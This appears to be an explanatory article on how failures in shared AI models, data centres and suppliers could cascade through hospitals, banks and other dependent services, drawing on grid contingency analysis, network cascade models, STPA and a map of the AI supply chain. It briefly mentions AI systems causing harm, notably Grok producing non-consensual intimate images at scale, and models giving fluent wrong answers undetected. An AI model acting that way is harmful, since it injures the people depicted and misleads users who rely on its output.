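# Where an AI failure would spread fastest through the systems that depend on it

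## What is a chokepoint, and when does a failure cascade?

In a cascade, one failure causes others, either in systems that depend on the failed one or in systems that take over its load. A blackout can spread this way when a power line trips and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then trip too. Researchers have found the same pattern in banking, telecommunications and transport. AI failures can also cascade, because hospitals, banks, shops and public offices run products that share AI models, data centres and software. A fault in a shared part can reach thousands of organisations that have never dealt with one another.

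A chokepoint is a component, organisation or decision that many systems depend on and cannot quickly replace. Its position makes it a chokepoint, even if it works without fault for decades. A cascade is an event, and it may begin in a part that nobody thought important.

### The layers under an AI product

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI business into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Tracing a failure requires a slightly different division, because electricity and the connections between companies can fail too. At the bottom are the chips that do the calculations. They sit in data centres, which need uninterrupted power and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the machines. A base model, a large general-purpose AI model that many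 products are built on, runs on those machines. Other firms reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another company's model or service. The application is the part the customer sees. It may include an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as running code or sending payments. At the top is a human user, who is supposed to read the result but may not.

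Suppose a traveller tells an airline's chatbot that she has missed her connection. The airline's application looks up her booking, adds the airline's standing instructions and sends everything to the model company through its API. The model company's software checks the airline's credentials and picks a server with spare capacity. That server, in a cloud company's data centre, runs the model on its chips and returns a reply. If the airline lets an AI agent rebook passengers, the agent then uses the reservation system to cancel her old seat and book a new one. All this takes seconds and involves at least four companies, though the traveller probably knows of only one.

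Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Trouble at one company can therefore affect a product at several layers at once.

Whether a component in this stack is a chokepoint depends on its substitutability, meaning how easily and quickly a service can carry on without it. What counts as quick depends on the service. Ten minutes to change models is fast for a marketing office but very slow for an ambulance dispatcher. A large supplier isn't necessarily a chokepoint, since a bakery that buys from the largest mill in the region can call another mill. A bottleneck differs from a chokepoint because it only slows things down. If a chip factory halted, new data centres would open late, but the chips already in place would keep working.

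### Three ways for many systems to fail together

A fault can pass along a chain. If a train breaks down and arrives late, its driver is late for the next train, and passengers on another line have to wait. A chain can also form a loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes power outages that cause internet outages, which cause further power outages.

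In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier, and no failure passes between them. For example, if every house on a new estate has the same model of boiler, all the boilers might go out on the first night of hard frost. Separating the houses would not help, and neither would a spare boiler of the same make. The space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, had backup O-ring seals in its booster rockets, but the primary and backup seals did not fail independently. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the backup also helped to convince managers that a cold-weather launch was safe. AI base models carry the same risk because a minor defect in one can appear in every product that relies on it.

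A failure can also spread when the load of the failed part shifts to the other parts and overwhelms them. When a bridge closes, for example, its traffic moves to the next bridge and can bring that one to a standstill too.

These three can look identical from outside. AI outages that overlap in time, as they did on 3 September 2026, could come from any of them, and only the companies' own records can show which. They can also combine, as when a shared flaw takes one provider offline and its customers then overload another.

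### Stopping, answering wrongly and acting harmfully

People notice when an AI model stops answering, because error messages appear and users call to complain. Customers who have a substitute switch to it. A harmful action also tends to leave evidence, such as a missing payment or a deleted file, though people may find it too late to undo the damage. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that malfunctions at a wastewater plant and discharges untreated effluent, affecting human health and marine life.

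The hardest failure to notice is a wrong answer from a model that appears to be working normally. The reply is fluent and arrives on time, so a monitor that counts replies and delays shows nothing wrong. Someone has to know the right answer to catch the error, and people often consult a model because they don't know it.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had such a failure in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes these as three separate faults in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. The faults were intermittent, and the company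 conceded that it had missed them for too long. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the announcement of causes and countermeasures to 12 September. Response time runs from the start of a failure until people or safeguards have noticed it, decided what to do and stopped it, so here it was more than a month.

Users did notice, but complaints that answers "got worse" are hard to tell from ordinary grumbling. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality when demand is high. Similar complaints arose in 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and that users felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints before it published an explanation.

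Wrong answers also bypass the usual backup, a switch to a second supplier, because they don't set off the alarm that triggers it. Meanwhile, they go into records, decisions and program code, where they remain after the company has repaired the model.

### People, contracts and habits

A sociotechnical system consists of people, rules and organisations as well as machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses systems safety to study AI. This engineering discipline looks for the causes of accidents in the structure of the whole system, including its management. In this view, a chokepoint can be the two engineers who know how to move a hospital to its backup model, a contract that ties the hospital to one supplier, or the habit of accepting whatever the model recommends. It can also be a lost skill. If no clerk remembers how to schedule operations by hand, the hospital can't use its manual fallback.

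Such skills are slow to rebuild. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) and found that crews had written down little of what made flight operations work, learning it instead from each other at sea. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment rose visibly.

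People can come to trust a system because it has worked so far. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a study of the *Challenger* disaster, which described how a practice that breaks safety rules comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper argues that this is now happening in AI development. For example, if an agent pays invoices and a human approves them, each month without a problem makes the approval look more like wasted time, even though a few such months are almost no evidence about rare errors.

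### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in some systems. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) argues that no part of any system is perfect, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. But in a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way that no designer foresaw, defeating the safeguards and baffling the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, with so little slack between parts that a fault in one affects the next before anyone can step in, the failures spread and can bring the system down.

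The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators did what their training prescribed, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

Perrow's argument applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand its failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a teacher falls ill, another can take the class. If a system met both conditions and could also kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow wanted it redesigned, scaled back or abandoned.

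Perrow's theory of normal accidents is narrower than its reputation suggests. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) excludes the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters because managers there had failed to play safe. Many computers failed over the date change in 2000, even after years of repairs, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. That result is a reason to doubt forecasts in which every AI fault spreads quickly through the economy.

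The reply came from researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work under time pressure with very few accidents. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings of the gear that stops the aircraft, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of a plane. Rochlin and colleagues credit constant cross-checking over several radio channels, and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing danger. Units also work below capacity, so that if one fails, others can take on its tasks without being overloaded.

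It is unclear how widely the high-reliability research applies. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later retrospective, cautions that the units studied were parts of larger organisations and may not represent them. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

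Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability school. Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which is lower on the chart, has a deadly history. The high-reliability school classed air traffic control as tightly coupled, but the system's designers had deliberately loosened the coupling with separate sectors, controlled handovers and ample distance between aircraft. On this view, coupling is a property of a particular design, and engineers usually have some choice about it, though loosening it makes the system less efficient.

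That seems the most useful of the three positions for AI. An application that cannot work without an immediate reply from one model is tightly coupled because someone designed it that way. The same application would have slack if it could fall back on a stored answer and a clerk. The aircraft carrier's methods transfer less easily, because a sailor can stop a landing, but nobody can intervene between two programs that exchange messages in milliseconds.

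### From interacting parts to institutions

Failures can also arise when every part does its job. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" in a wider sense, for effects that build up as components interact, whether or not anything has broken. In the paper's example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a crisis, and a base model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report.

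Neumann and Singh call this a component cascade. It comes with a stakeholder cascade, in which the model's developer, the firm that builds the application and the user each control some components and usually see only those. Publishing the model's internals does not solve the problem, because the software around it may stay closed. Auditors commonly test either the base model alone or the finished application without examining its parts, so they can miss what the combination does or fail to explain it. Neumann and Singh argue from a constructed case and do not measure how often such effects occur, but their point about testing holds regardless of the frequency.

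Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, look at the damage to society and sort it into four levels:

- **Single model:** many organisations adopt one model, and its errors turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation alike.
- **Multiple models:** separate models fail in step, for instance because their developers used similar data or designs.
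- **Model and platform:** a large platform spreads or amplifies what the model does, as when the chatbot Grok produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the social network X.
- **Model and institution:** a model becomes part of policing, finance or government, as when predictive policing builds old biases into decisions about where to send officers.

The first two levels are the most relevant to sudden failure, while harm at the institutional level may take years to build up. Hacker and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from how much computation was used to train a model. A small model deep inside critical infrastructure may not meet that test, even though its position could make it a chokepoint.

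### Harm that jumps

Damage is discontinuous when it jumps at a threshold instead of growing in proportion to the fault. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850. If one fails, the other nine handle about 94 each and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight receive about 106 each. If overloaded servers crash, all eight go down and the service stops. Mathematical models of cascades have a similar threshold, where each failed system brings down one more on average.

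A threshold can also be a length of time. A hospital pharmacy may manage for a morning with yesterday's printed lists, but then every ward runs into trouble within the same hour.

A good safety record is weak evidence that a system is far from such a threshold. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in its own country over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the other conditions that made Bhopal a catastrophe were absent each time.

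## How do engineers model cascades and find weak points?

Engineers simulate failures in a model of a system because a good safety record doesn't show how close the system is to its threshold. Grid operators do this routinely, using a method called contingency analysis.

### Removing one part at a time

Engineers start with a snapshot of the grid that shows which lines are in service, how much power each station produces and how much each district draws. They take one line out of the model and solve the equations for how current spreads over the remaining lines. Next they check for lines carrying more than their limit and for places where the voltage is too high or too low. They then put the line back and repeat the test with another. A grid that stays within these limits after any single loss meets the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components. *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies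 for online security assessment* (2013) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, requires operators to meet this criterion.

The result depends on which parts planners remove. Under NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4*, a single contingency can be the loss of a generator, a transmission circuit, a transformer, a device that steadies the voltage, or one pole of a direct-current line. In a harder test, planners remove a generator, allow for the adjustments operators would make, and then remove something else. They must also account for parts that are already out of service, and under NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, they can't ignore a known outage just because it is short.

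Even a long list can leave out the safeguards. A protection system detects a fault and disconnects the faulty section, and an analysis that assumes it will work will make the grid look safer than it is. In *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5*, the US energy regulator, FERC, proposed to approve a revised standard, partly because of the need to study single points of failure in these systems. According to Texas RE (2024), which oversees grid reliability in Texas, the revised standard took effect in July 2023, and companies had two more years to plan how to correct the weaknesses they found. The equivalent in an AI service would be the monitor that is supposed to detect a fault and switch to the backup.

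### Why nobody checks every combination

N-1 analysis can miss two losses that are harmless separately but disastrous together. To find these, engineers use N-k analysis, which removes k components at once, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable as k grows. The table gives figures for a grid of 3,000 components, assuming one second per calculation.

| Components lost together | Combinations | Computing time |
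|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 4,498,500 | 52 days |
| 3 | about 4.5 billion | about 142 years |
| 4 | about 3.4 trillion | about 107,000 years |

Each component added to a combination multiplies the work roughly a thousandfold, so faster computers don't solve the problem. Engineers instead try to rule out safe combinations in bulk. On a model of the Polish grid with about 3,000 buses (the junctions where lines meet), the method in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* certified 99.9% of all pairs as safe and left 0.1% for direct analysis. This result doesn't cover larger combinations.

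Outage rankings made in advance also become unreliable as conditions on the grid change. An outage that does no harm under light load can be critical when the grid is under stress, as *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) points out. The paper proposes a generative model that uses the grid's current state to suggest combinations of outages likely to be severe. For the same number of full calculations, the model found worse cases than random sampling did, but random sampling is a weak baseline and the largest test grid had only 118 buses.

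Finding the first overload is easier than simulating what happens after it. ITC Holdings (2023), an American transmission company, calls accurate simulation of a cascade "extremely difficult" in its planning criteria. As a rule of thumb, its planners instead treat three or more further elements tripping after the initial event as a sign of a cascade.

An N-1 analysis of AI services would simulate the loss of one model provider or data centre at a time and calculate where its requests would go. This would require data on each provider's normal load and spare capacity, and the rules by which customers switch. Probably no single organisation has all of this information.

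### Four kinds of dependency

Engineers need to know which components depend on which before they can remove any from a model. They usually start with a classification from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Petit and Lewis (2015) explain in a summary of the scheme that a dependency runs one way, while an interdependency runs both ways. Rinaldi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of interdependency, and Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions for a course on health care infrastructure.

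In a physical interdependency, each system needs a material product of the other. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. In a cyber interdependency, the product is information, such as the signals that control a power grid or direct railway wagons. An AI data centre depends physically on its electricity supply, and an airline's chatbot has a cyber dependency on the model company's API.

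Geographic interdependency comes from being in the same place. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both and stop the traffic overhead, even though none of the three affects the others in normal use. A diagram that shows only who supplies whom would not reveal this risk of common-cause failure. Two AI companies with no business connection can have the same exposure if they rent space in one building.

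The fourth kind, logical interdependency, covers all other links between systems, which usually involve human decisions. In one of the original examples, more people drive on holiday when petrol prices are low, which causes traffic jams. With AI, a hospital might suspend its diagnostic tool because another hospital has reported errors in a similar one.

Infrastructure assessments rarely include logical links and tend to file them under "human factors", according to *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016). To trace these links, an analyst would need budgets, internal rules, staffing requirements, training details and continuity plans, which engineers do not normally collect. The classification is still in official use, for example at the Virginia Department of Emergency Management. It helps people remember what to look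 for, but it doesn't estimate how likely a failure is to cross a link or how long that would take.

### When failure depends on the neighbours

Network models reduce each system to a node and each connection to a link, then add a rule for how failure spreads. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses a rule in which a node fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours fails after one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours fails only after two of them do, because one in six is about 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can make it fail, and stable otherwise.

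A small failure can spread through the whole network only if the vulnerable nodes form a large connected cluster. The condition comes from counting links. A failure that arrives at a node with k links has used one of them and can leave by the other k − 1. Averaged over the network, the number of further vulnerable nodes that each failure reaches is

R = Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) / z

Here p(k) is the share of nodes with k links, ρ(k) is the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of links. R is the spread factor for the early part of a cascade, and large cascades become possible when it exceeds 1. If every node has three links and is vulnerable, R is 2.

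Adding links can make a network either more or less dangerous. A failure can't spread far if nodes have very few links, and if they have very many, one failed neighbour has little effect on a node whose other neighbours are healthy. At a threshold of 0.18, Watts found large cascades when nodes averaged between roughly one and six links. Near the upper end, large cascades were rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 random trials, 999 failures stayed small and one took down the entire network, though its initial shock was no different from the others.

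In this model, highly connected nodes, or hubs, can limit cascades because more of their neighbours must fail before they do. At a threshold of 0.22, a node with 20 links doesn't fail until five of its neighbours have. Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, removed the best-connected 10% of nodes from simulated networks of 2,000 nodes, as a regulator might break up the largest firms. At that threshold, the average cascade grew from 0.86% of the network to 23.1%. The number of trials in which a cascade reached more than a tenth of the network rose from zero to 377 out of 1,000.

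The effect holds only in a narrow range. At a threshold of 0.10, removing the hubs cut the average cascade from 90% of the network to about 43%. Networks with more evenly spread links showed no sudden change at any threshold. Cachero also started every cascade at an ordinary node, so the results don't cover failures that begin in a hub, the main worry about a large AI provider.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured the threshold for AI services. Watts had in mind people and firms that copy one another, for instance when choosing a technology. The rule could describe companies that abandon a model after enough competitors have done so. It fits less well for a product with one indispensable supplier, because that product fails as soon as the supplier does, even if all its other neighbours are healthy.

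### When load moves elsewhere

Overloads need a different rule. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, let every pair of nodes exchange one unit of traffic by the shortest route. The load L on a node is the number of shortest routes that run through it. Its capacity C is somewhat larger:

C = (1 + a)L

The tolerance a is a node's spare capacity, so a = 0.2 means 20% more than the node normally needs. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes, and some nodes exceed their capacity and fail too. The calculation repeats with the remaining nodes until none is overloaded and the cascade ends.

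Motter and Lai found that the outcome depended heavily on which node failed first. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few carried most of the traffic, a random failure usually did little. But with 20% spare capacity, losing one of the busiest nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, the largest connected part of the network shrank by over 20%. A network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. On a map of the western US grid, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half the network connected, even with 100% spare capacity.

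Overloads can also appear far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied a version of the model to the British high-voltage grid and found that losing one line overloaded distant ones. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers still lack a complete mathematical account of these distant effects. An operator who watches only the failed component's neighbours may therefore miss overloads elsewhere.

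Most such models treat each failed node separately, according to *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026). If two nodes fail together and share a neighbour, the models may send both loads to it and count its spare capacity twice. Two AI companies that name the same third company as their backup could make this mistake. The paper derives the exact condition under which the surviving nodes can absorb all the load, and the minimum load that must go unserved when they can't.

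### When two networks need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint of work published in 2010) models a network of power stations that need computers to control them and a network of computers that need the stations for electricity. Each node in one network depends on exactly one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

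The cascade goes back and forth between the power and communication networks. When some power stations fail, the computers that depend on them fail too. This breaks the communication network into pieces, and computers outside the largest piece stop working. The power stations that depend on those computers then shut down, which breaks up the power network further. The cycle repeats until nothing else fails.

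A single random network needs an average of just over one link per node to hold together, while two interdependent ones need 2.4554. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large working core until about 75% of its nodes are lost, but an interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops from about 31% to almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes isolated networks as falling apart gradually and interdependent ones abruptly.

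Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they help less when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. If the damage levels off, operators could easily think that the worst is over. In simulations close to the critical point, however, it levelled off for many rounds before some of the networks disintegrated completely.

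In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, no node has a battery, a spare supplier or a manual mode, so each node fails as soon as its partner does. Any of these backups would make the networks less dependent on each other. To apply the model to data centres and power stations, engineers would need to know how many have no backup and how long the others could run on theirs.

### A map can mislead

All of these models simplify how things really flow. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much that matters. They removed up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and from a standard test network, either at random or in order of importance. They then compared two measures based only on the map of connections with the blackout size in a simulation that included the physics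 of electricity.

By all the measures, losing important nodes was worse on average than losing random ones, but the measures often differed in individual cases. Connectivity loss measures how many generators each point can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.477 across all simulations and only 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still produced very large blackouts.

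Electricity divides among all available paths according to Kirchhoff's laws, the rules that govern currents in a circuit, rather than simply moving to the nearest surviving neighbour. In a small example from the paper, a simple network model gives a failed node's load to the two nodes beside it. In the real circuit, the power takes a different route, and one of those two nodes carries none.

The choice of measure also changes which nodes seem most important. The worst nodes to lose are those on the largest number of shortest routes if damage is measured by path length, and those with the most links if it is measured by connectivity. In the blackout simulation, they were the nodes that carried the most power. Losing ten of these cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. These results contradict an earlier study's argument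 that losing lightly used nodes could do disproportionate damage, although the two studies measured load differently.

Hines and colleagues also used a simplified power model, so their blackout sizes are estimates. Their objection still applies to AI, because contracts, prices and routing software determine where requests to an AI model go, and a supplier diagram shows none of these. The diagram can suggest possible chokepoints, but confirming one requires figures for load, spare capacity and switching.

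### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Every method so far starts from a failure. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also looks for accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

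STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what information comes back. Next, they ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a person or piece of software might give an unsafe command, or a safe command might not take effect.

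A command can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose a hospital has software that can switch it from its usual AI model to a backup:

- The software doesn't switch, although the usual model is giving wrong answers.
- It switches when the backup is already overloaded.
- It switches too early, before the backup has the current patient records.
- It ends the switch too soon and returns to the usual model before engineers have repaired it.

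The last step often points to a controller acting on false information. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs vibrated as they unfolded and the sensors registered a landing. In Thomas's (2024) analysis, the software was correct but acted on the false signal that the spacecraft was on the ground, so it shut down the engines 40 metres up. An automatic switch between AI models could likewise act on false information about whether a model is healthy.

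Engineers can also use the method to find safeguards that depend on the same component whose failure they are meant to handle. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, it also cut power to the unit that ran the system, so the smoke valves could not operate. The manufacturer had estimated one such battery failure per 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

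STPA needs people who know how the system is both built and run. It deals with worst cases and gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of dangers without showing which are most likely. Its diagrams usually leave out physical proximity, so they would miss the power line and the cable under the bridge. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Since they are promoting the method, independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

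### Measuring speed

A list of weak points doesn't show whether anyone could act in time. For that, the spread factor R needs a clock. If a failure takes an average step time s to pass from one system to the next, it has passed through t/s steps by time t. Starting from one failed system, and counting n completed steps, the total number of failures is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1)

In an example with invented figures, each failed system brings down three more, so R = 3, and each step takes ten minutes.

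| Minutes since the first failure | New failures | Total failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 13 |
| 30 | 27 | 40 |
| 40 | 81 | 121 |
| 50 | 243 | 364 |
| 60 | 729 | 1,093 |

If people or safeguards stop the cascade after 30 minutes, 40 systems have failed, compared with 1,093 after 60 minutes. Halving the response time cuts the number of failures by a factor of about 27, because two thirds of them happen in the last ten minutes of the hour.

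Slowing the cascade works just as well. With a step time of 20 minutes instead of ten, a 60-minute response also ends with 40 failures. With a step time of five minutes, it would end with almost 800,000. At the original ten-minute step time, reducing R from 3 to 2 would cut the total at 60 minutes from 1,093 to 127. If R is below 1, the chain dies out even if nobody responds. At R = 0.5, it reaches two systems on average, including the one that failed first.

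Engineers can make a first estimate of R through contingency analysis, by removing each component in turn, counting how many others fail directly as a result, and averaging the counts. They can estimate step times from past incidents. Both figures will be rough. R may rise as the surviving systems run out of spare capacity, and it must fall once few systems are left to fail. Averages also hide differences between links. A program may pass on an error in milliseconds while a clerk takes a day, and the fast links determine how far the failure spreads before anyone notices. A typical failure may also be very different from the worst one, as Watts's 1,000 trials showed.

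A common-cause failure doesn't follow this curve. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same base model and it begins to give wrong answers at noon. All 1,000 have a faulty model immediately, so there is no chain of failures to interrupt. Responding after 30 minutes instead of 60 halves their exposure time but doesn't change the number of companies exposed. Only the response time and the reach of the flaw matter, and reach depends on decisions made before the failure, such as how many companies adopted the model or received the change at once.

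The two patterns can also combine. If a shared flaw disables 100 systems at once and each starts its own cascade with R = 3 and a ten-minute step, 4,000 systems will have failed after half an hour and 109,300 after an hour, provided that the cascades don't overlap.

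## Which organisations do most AI systems depend on?

The organisations with the most connections in the AI industry are Google, the chip designer NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) bases this ranking on a map of the industry built from more than 13,000 public documents. The order changes with the measure used, and a failure at a company with many connections wouldn't always spread quickly.

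### Building a map from public documents

Each node on the map is an organisation, and each link is a relationship such as supplying a model, investing or forming a partnership. Supply links run from supplier to customer, while partnership links run both ways.

The search began with 36 providers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. For each provider and each month since November 2022, software searched Google for the provider's name with words such as "partnership", "acquisition" or "licensing". It kept up to 15 results from each general search and up to five from each search of three business and technology news sites. A language model read every page twice and listed the pairs of organisations, how they were related, which one supplied the other, and whether the relationship was established, proposed or over. In one entry, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok,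 uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

Language models sometimes invent facts, so Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. They confirmed every checked detail of 45. They could not check four, for instance because the page no longer existed, and in one the model had labelled an established relationship as proposed. None of the 46 checkable relationships was invented, but a sample of that size can't rule out that about 6% of all the relationships are. The check also can't find relationships that the model missed.

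The raw data contained 100,079 relationships and 15,406 names. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation, removed individual people and unclear relationships, and dropped any organisation that appeared fewer than three times. They counted reports of the same relationship in the same month only once. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

### The ranking depends on the measure

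The simplest measure is degree, the number of links an organisation has. Google leads with 1,345 established business links, followed by NVIDIA with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771.

An organisation's betweenness is the share of the shortest routes between other organisations that pass through it. In Motter and Lai's cascade model, a node's load is nearly the same quantity. Google leads on this measure too, with about 16% of the routes, ahead of NVIDIA with 12%.

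An organisation's two-hop descendants are everyone it reaches downstream in one or two steps, such as its customers and their customers. NVIDIA has the most, with 1,817, slightly ahead of Google with 1,773.

All these figures include investments and partnerships, which an outage would not normally travel along. The next table counts only supply relationships.

| Organisation | Links | Betweenness | Reached within two steps |
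|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 0.072 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 0.051 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 0.042 | 852 |
| NVIDIA | 275 | 0.048 | 1,017 |
| Anthropic | 236 | 0.029 | 924 |
| Amazon | 198 | 0.027 | 1,018 |
| Together AI | 78 | 0.008 | 877 |

Amazon has fewer than half of Google's links but reaches almost exactly as many organisations. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, has less than a fifth of Google's links but reaches more organisations than OpenAI does. A small supplier with one very well-connected customer can score highly on reach, because the count includes all of that customer's customers. But a failure at the supplier would affect them only if the customer in the middle had no substitute for it.

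SpringRank places organisations on a scale so that suppliers tend to rank above their customers, even when some links form loops. Among organisations with at least 50 supply links, counting repeats in different months, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC scores highest, at 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq and the data-centre company Crusoe. Buyers such as US federal agencies, the US military and Uber rank near the bottom. For links that involve models, Together AI and Amazon rank highest, and OpenAI isn't in the top six.

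TSMC isn't among the 15 organisations with the most links, so a ranking by links alone would miss it. However, its factories are a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint, because a failure there would reach customers more slowly than a cloud or API outage, which can affect them within seconds. SpringRank shows who supplies whom, but not how soon a customer would notice a supplier's failure.

### Bridges between clusters

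To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues first divided the network into communities, using an algorithm that groups organisations with many neighbours in common. One community of 463 members includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip designer AMD. Another, with 430 members, includes Anthropic, Amazon and US federal agencies. A third contains the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

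About 55% of all links run from one of these communities to another, so the divisions between them would probably do little to stop a failure from spreading. Investment links form more distinct groups, because the same investors and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly.

An organisation's cross-community degree is the number of its neighbours that belong to other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. When only links about models are counted, OpenAI leads with 213, followed by Google with 177 and Anthropic with 168. These three have similar counts, but in computing hardware NVIDIA leads by far with 165, while AMD is second with 48.

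Cen and colleagues conclude that a few organisations are central to the network and act as bridges within it, and that the network is sensitive to their failure. They infer this from the organisations' positions and do not simulate the loss of any of them. In Hines and colleagues' tests on power grids, position in the network only loosely predicted the damage from a failure. Cen and colleagues' overall community analysis also counts lawsuits and regulation as connections. It places the United States in the same community as the Chinese companies, although a government that restricts a company's trade doesn't depend on it as a customer does.

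### How concentrated is the supply?

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the links are distributed. It is 0 if every company has the same number and approaches 1 if a single company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the companies' squared shares. Four companies with 25% each give an HHI of 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the HHI is 0.52. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

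Cen and colleagues calculated these figures for established relationships between companies.

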